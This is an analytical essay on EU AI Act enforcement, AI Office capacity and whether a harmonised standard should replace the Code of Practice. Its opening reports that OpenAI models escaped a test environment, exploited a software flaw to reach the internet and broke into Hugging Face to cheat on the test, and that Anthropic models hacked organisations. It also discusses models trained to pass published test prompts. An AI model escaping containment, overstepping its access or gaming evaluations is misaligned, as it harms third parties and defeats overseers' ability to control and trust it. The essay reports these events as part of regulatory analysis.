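In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an environment where the company was testing their hacking abilities. They exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The German broadcaster DW reported that one of the models was the recently launched GPT-5.6 Sol and another was a more capable model that had not yet been released. Days later,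 Anthropic disclosed that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests.

Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business outlet Yicai). Commission officials contradicted him on 31 July, saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before the incidents became public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters).

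The Commission's answer rebuts the claim about the blog post, but it confirms that the Commission relied on the companies to come forward, which companies do not always do. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed an incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

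The AI Office has other ways to learn about problems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure reporting tool for people who work with providers, and a separate channel for companies that build products on their models. An engineer who knew that a company had left a bad result out of its Model Report could use the secure tool to report it.

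### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked companies how much access they give to external evaluators and what they do with safety recommendations from outside. It also asked how they monitor the use of their models after release and how they prevent people or AI from stealing them. In addition, more than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

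Virkkunen did not name the recipients in August, but she said that some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacking incidents. According to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office had decided that the documents the two companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. Virkkunen again listed security, external evaluation and monitoring as the subjects of the requests, so these may be the same requests as in August.

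The questions about evaluators' access address one of the clearest gaps between the Code and company practice. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation. By early December, the Commission had apparently neither announced such an evaluation nor imposed a fine. A slow start would not be unusual. Christoph notes that the Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months of gaining similar powers over large online platforms, but none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year.

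### Does the Act cover tests before release?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the July incident. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that OpenAI probably had no duty to report it, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, disagrees about this incident but warns that companies may not have to report future ones.

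The exemption fits the unreleased model better than GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol was already on the EU market when it escaped, OpenAI was testing a model the Act covered.

The same problem affects the AI Office's own evaluations. Stan writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but Article 92 applies to "general-purpose AI models", which the Act defines to exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But a provider must notify the Commission as soon as it can foresee that its model will cross the computation threshold, so some duties begin before a model is on the market. The power to order interim measures also suggests that the Commission expects to be able to block a release, although an implementing regulation cannot extend the Act.

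Once a model is on the market, the AI Office can ask how the company tested it beforehand. A check at this stage can still lead to new safeguards or a withdrawal if the model runs on the company's servers, but it is much less useful if people have already downloaded the model.

### Staff and outside help

Reports of the AI Office's staff numbers differ slightly. Stan counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models in July 2026. Pisonero Hernández reported in June, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, that Virkkunen had put the AI safety unit at more than 40 people in a parliamentary reply, out of more than 140 in the whole AI Office. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds. At the end of July, the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, according to McNeil (2026) in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. The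 non-profit Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

As a rough estimate, suppose a thorough evaluation takes three people 20 working days for each of the Code's four named risks. Each model would then take 240 working days (3 × 20 × 4), slightly more than one person's working year. Ten people who did nothing else could evaluate about nine models a year. But the staff also have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and answer companies' questions. The AI Office now also supervises AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms.

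Outside experts can fill part of the gap. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, and Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, advises the AI Office on model testing. The European Commission has also invited bids for technical assistance on AI safety, including a contract for evaluating AI agents. But Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models, and the companies need the same people for the external evaluations the Code requires.

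The AI Office can save effort by checking a sample of the records. If software faults had spoiled six of the 60 hacking challenges, staff who read 20 records chosen at random would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one. They could then ask the company to explain the rest. But reading records is a poor way to discover abilities that the company's testers never brought out, so the AI Office would still need to test some models itself.

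## Should a harmonised standard replace the Code?

A harmonised standard could usefully specify how companies describe their evaluations and report the results. It should not specify which tests they run, because the standard would take years to write, would be public, and could not be changed quickly by the AI Office when a test stopped working. The question is still hypothetical, because the Commission has not asked for a standard on general-purpose models.

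### No request and no announced review

On 21 October 2026, the European Parliament's research service reported that the Commission had made no such request, and the Commission does not appear to have made one since. The standards now under development are for high-risk systems, but some might still help. For example, ISO/IEC 23282, the draft on testing language systems, could supply methods for the simpler tests of a general-purpose model.

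The Act treats the Code as a stopgap until a standard exists. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank the European Policy Centre, likewise describes the Code as a tool for companies to use while external bodies develop the technical standards. But the Commission has not asked any body to develop them, so no replacement for the Code is being prepared. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Safety and Security Chapter wrote, in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's copy, that they hoped the chapter could be "a starting point for global standards".

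Torchio and Goodger expected a review of the Code by 2027 at the latest. By early December 2026, the Commission had apparently not announced one. It has preferred to explain the Code rather than renegotiate it. In its October 2026 report on responsibility for risk, the Commission interprets a single commitment from its wording, context and purpose, much as a court would interpret a statute. The commitment requires a company to decide who oversees systemic risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance that the process works. The report gives companies a checklist for these decisions.

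### The case for a standard

The usual argument for a standard is legal certainty. A company about to release a model wants to know whether its evaluation is good enough, and the Code often defines this with terms such as "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art". A standard would help only if it were more specific. If it only required the company to allow enough attempts at each task and to record its reasons, the company would be as uncertain as before.

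A cited standard would also give a presumption of conformity, which the Code cannot. A company that followed the standard would not have to defend its choice of, say, three attempts at each hacking challenge.

That protection becomes a problem when the standard is out of date. If it prescribed three attempts and researchers then showed that 12 reveal far more, companies could keep using three without losing the presumption until the Commission restricted or withdrew the citation. In the meantime, the AI Office could still order a company to reduce a serious systemic risk, even without a breach of the Act, but it would find it harder to fine anyone for a weak evaluation.

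Another argument for a standard is that companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, could follow the standard without signing anything and get the same presumption of conformity as everyone else. The Commission can no longer put all providers in the same position by approving the Code, because the amended *Article 56* of the EU AI Act does not let it give a code general validity.

However, Meta could carry out the Code's measures without signing it, and show the AI Office that it had done so. A standard would be voluntary too, so a company that disliked its contents could refuse to follow it. A standard would give providers an equal opportunity to prove compliance, but would not make them all run the same tests.

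The best argument for a harmonised standard is comparability. Companies report success after one attempt, 12 attempts or up to 30, so outsiders cannot rank their models. A common rule would solve this. It need not be a harmonised standard, because the international network of government AI institutes has already published common methods for automated tests. But companies are free to ignore those methods, and the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard would give them a reason to follow it.

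The value of a standard also depends on how many companies would use it. The AI Office can discuss an evaluation with each of the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's chairs had in mind, but that would be much harder with a hundred. *From Code to Compliance* (Prović, 2025) put the number of models above the computation threshold at about 33 in July 2025. If the threshold stays where it is and training gets cheaper, the case for a standard will strengthen.

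### Consensus and the forefront of research

Standards bodies work by consensus, so they tend to adopt methods that most experts already accept. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission praised standards for reflecting "the state of the art and the consensus by industry and societal players". State of the art and consensus are nearly the same for high-risk systems, but they can conflict for systemic-risk models because the Code defines the state of the art as going beyond what providers accept.

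The drafters could try to avoid this by writing "use state-of-the-art elicitation" into the standard, as the Code does. But under the Commission's checklist for citing standards, the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and others should be able to reproduce the tests. The open wording that keeps the Code current could therefore prevent the Commission from citing the standard. A fixed list of techniques would make the standard easier to cite, but it would become outdated sooner.

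### Tests that everyone can read

Since the *Public.Resource.Org* judgment, the public has been entitled to read cited standards. This access is good for law but bad for test questions. Suppose a standard contained 200 prompts that try to trick a model into helping with a cyberattack. A company could train its model to refuse 199 of them, yet testers with 200 new prompts might still succeed 30 times. The official failure rate would be 0.5%, but the rate on new prompts, which matters more to a possible target such as a hospital, would be 15%.

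Tests of ability can overstate or understate how dangerous a model is. A model looks more dangerous than it is if it has memorised the answers to a published biology test, and safer than it is if its provider has trained it to fail those questions.

A standard could avoid both problems by describing how to write the questions without printing them. It could specify the skills to cover, the range of difficulty and the minimum number of questions. The AI Office or a government institute could keep a secret set of questions and replace it regularly. This would work, but the standard would fix the design of the test, and whoever kept the questions would control much of what the test measured.

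Some test material is too dangerous to publish. A thorough test of whether a model can help someone grow a virus may need an answer key that would itself serve as instructions. Evaluators can use a harmless organism as a stand-in, which the Code allows, or leave the test to a government institute with secure facilities. A harmonised standard could describe the stand-in but could hardly include the secret test, because providers cannot follow a text they aren't allowed to see.

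### Who would write it

Corporate Europe Observatory's complaints about secrecy and corporate influence in JTC 21 would apply to a new standard too. The Commission defends industry's central role there by pointing out that the work requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of standards. By the same reasoning, a handful of companies would have great influence over a standard for systemic-risk models, since they employ many of the experts and would be its only users.

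The drafting of the Code had similar problems. Torchio and Goodger cite another Corporate Europe Observatory report, which found that industry had its own workshops and privileged access to the Commission. They add that experts in the working groups complained of a lack of transparency in the final months. EU law regulates participation in standard-setting, and the Commission's request for high-risk standards obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they involve small firms and civil society. No EU law regulates the drafting of codes, so the Commission has much discretion over it.

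On the other hand, the 13 people who wrote the Code had no financial interests in the field, whereas a company's employees can draft a standard. Prović, who works at the AI Office, argues that independent chairs who weigh comments from a wide public may be a more legitimate model than standards bodies, where participation fees can exclude smaller groups. She acknowledges that the consultation can become tokenistic. The Code's process seems better at keeping the writers independent, while standard-setting seems to have better rules for constraining them. The Commission could adopt such rules for the Code, as Torchio and Goodger recommend, but it would be harder to keep companies from drafting a standard.

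The Commission would also have less control over a standard than over the Code. It facilitated the drafting of the Code, but it told the Ombudsman that it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements. When it reviews the finished text, it can block a bad test more easily than it can get a better one written.

### 41 months against nine

The Commission sent its first request for high-risk standards on 22 May 2023, according to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. The first standard, EN 18286, took effect as a cited standard almost 41 months later. The Code took less time. The chairs of its safety chapter count nine months from their appointment to its publication, and Prović counts eleven months for the whole process.

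| Starting point | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First request for standards, May 2023 | CEN and CENELEC publish EN 18286, July 2026 | 38 months |
| First request for standards, May 2023 | Citation of EN 18286 takes effect, October 2026 | Almost 41 months |
| Publication of the final Act, July 2024 | Citation of EN 18286 takes effect, October 2026 | 27 months |
| Appointment of the Code's chairs | Publication of the Code, July 2025 | 9 months |
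| Start of the Code's drafting process | Publication of the Code, July 2025 | 11 months |

Comparing 41 months with nine is unfair to the standards bodies, because they spent the first 14 months working from a bill that was still changing. It is fairest to count their time from the publication of the final Act, and to count the Code's time up to the Commission's favourable opinion. That opinion came three weeks after the Code was published and is roughly equivalent to the citation of a standard. On that basis, the standard took 27 months and the Code 10 to 12, so the standard took more than twice as long, rather than more than four times as long.

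The Code was also easier to write. It did not need the approval of national standards bodies, and it could build on safety policies that several companies had already written. It left the choice of tests and pass marks to providers, but it still missed its legal deadline by ten weeks.

A standard on testing for dangerous capabilities would probably take longer than EN 18286 did. EN 18286 concerns quality management, a subject the standards bodies know well. The accuracy and robustness standards are closer to model evaluation, and DIN listed new projects on them only in August 2026.

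How much longer a standard would take depends on what caused the delay. If the main causes were the novelty of the work and the search for consensus, as JTC 21's slides suggest, a smaller committee with a narrower subject might be quicker. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that Commission officials instead blamed a shortage of technical expertise. If they are right, a standard on model evaluation would take even longer, because fewer people have the relevant expertise and companies also need them as external evaluators.

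The EU is trying to speed up the system. CEN-CENELEC set up a small drafting group in October 2025, and Commission officials promised to check the AI standards before the public enquiry, which should reveal serious faults earlier. On 6 October 2026, the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation that would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Under the proposal, companies could use interim results to support conformity, and other standards organisations could contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised.

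In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software, and notes that the present rules have adapted poorly to fast-moving technology. But Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed to the proposal, and four years is still a long time in AI. If the Commission requested a standard in January 2027 and the process again took 41 months, providers could first rely on it in June 2030.

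### Common specifications

The Commission could write the rules itself as common specifications, but only after a request for a standard had failed. The Commission would then decide the content instead of JTC 21.

Industry groups oppose a proposal to extend common specifications to more EU laws. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications* (2025) argues that the extension would create a parallel structure and undermine the partnership between public authorities and industry. This objection has less force for model evaluation, because CEN and CENELEC have no project in that area for the Commission to duplicate.

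*Common Specifications*, by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), raises more practical problems. Copyright questions remain unresolved, which could make common specifications less accessible and less compatible with international rules. Extending their use before the wider reform of standardisation could also cause fragmentation and uncertainty. The October proposal from the Commission would clarify when the Commission may use them, so it makes sense to wait for that reform.

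Any tests named in the specifications would go out of date first. A company with a better method would have to justify departing from them, which would discourage the innovation that the Code promotes. Common specifications would therefore suit reporting rules better than a list of tests.

### A two-year cycle for the Code

The chairs of the safety chapter proposed that the Commission review and update it regularly, for example every two years. Reviews would involve independent experts and other stakeholders but could be less thorough than the original drafting. In very rare cases, an emergency update could take effect immediately. Between reviews, the AI Office would issue guidance on new developments.

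If the Code were reviewed every two years, a discovery would come a year before the next review on average. If the review took six months, the discovery would enter the Code after about 18 months. That is slow, but the Code's references to the state of the art already oblige companies to consider better methods in the meantime. The Code's specific figures would become outdated first. For example, its guideline of 20 business days for an evaluation may be too short for models that work on a task for weeks.

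The harder problem is who would decide on changes to the Code. Under Osborne Clarke's text of Article 56, the AI Office encourages and facilitates reviews and the Commission assesses the result, but the article does not specify who drafts the changes or whether a company's signature carries over to a new version. An emergency update would be especially awkward because a signatory that rejected it could leave the Code and try to prove compliance in its own way.

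Each review would also reopen old disputes. Torchio and Goodger want the next one to require interim Model Reports before release and to restore the whistleblower protections in earlier drafts. Companies could equally ask for weaker rules on external evaluation. The Commission could limit this bargaining by updating the technical appendices every two years and the main commitments less often.

Someone would also have to notice when an emergency update was needed. In July 2025, the chairs warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for following the frontier of AI development and working out what it meant for the Office, and they recommended a foresight unit. Companies' Frameworks would help, because companies must estimate in them when a future model will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far. If several companies expected to reach a new tier within six months, the AI Office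 could review the relevant measures before they did.

### A narrow standard on reporting and access

A narrow standard could cover the parts of an evaluation that change slowly and leave the choice of tests to the Code.

| Subject | What the standard could fix | What would go out of date first |
|---|---|---|
| Terms | The meaning of an attempt, a refusal and a solved task | Definitions that assume a single model working alone |
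| Statistics | Reporting of sample sizes, margins of error and separate totals for successes, failures and refusals | The numbers of attempts at which companies report results |
| Documentation | The contents of a test record and how to choose sample transcripts at random | Rules written for short transcripts, once one test runs for weeks |
| Evaluator access | Standard contract terms and defined levels of access | The list of technical features at each level |

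Such a standard would let anyone reading two companies' results see whether they had counted the same thing. It would also restore two ideas that were dropped from the Code or weakened in it: the duty to report uncertainty and the aim that other teams can run the same test. It would not specify which hacking test a company should use or what score is safe.

JTC 21 would write the text and the European Commission would decide whether to cite it. Industry influence would matter less for a standard on calculating margins of error, because the method involves few value judgements. Evaluator access is more contentious, since companies have an interest in limiting it. The AI Office is already working on access through the Commission's report on evaluators' qualifications and its workshop on embedded evaluations, planned for January 2027. It would be sensible to finish that work before asking a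 committee to standardise access.

The tests themselves would remain in the Code, company practice and AI Office guidance. The procedure proposed by The Future Society and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative would let the AI Office recognise new state-of-the-art methods without reopening the Code or the standard.

The Act says providers may rely on the Code only "until a harmonised standard is published". One legal risk is that it is unclear whether they could still rely on the Code for duties that a narrow standard did not cover. Legislators could remove the doubt with a short amendment that kept the Code available for those duties.

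The Commission could also get comparable reports without a harmonised standard. Article 53(5) lets it adopt delegated acts on how providers measure and calculate what they put in their technical documentation, so that others can compare and verify it. The article mentions computation and energy use in particular, but the documentation of systemic-risk models also includes evaluation results. If the power extends to those results, the rules would bind every provider, including Meta.

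Another option is to use an international standard that the Commission does not cite. According to the Code's preamble, signatories may be able to rely on international standards where these cover the Code's provisions. A company could then use an ISO standard for its statistics and the Code for everything else. It would gain no presumption of conformity, but it would clearly keep its right to rely on the Code.
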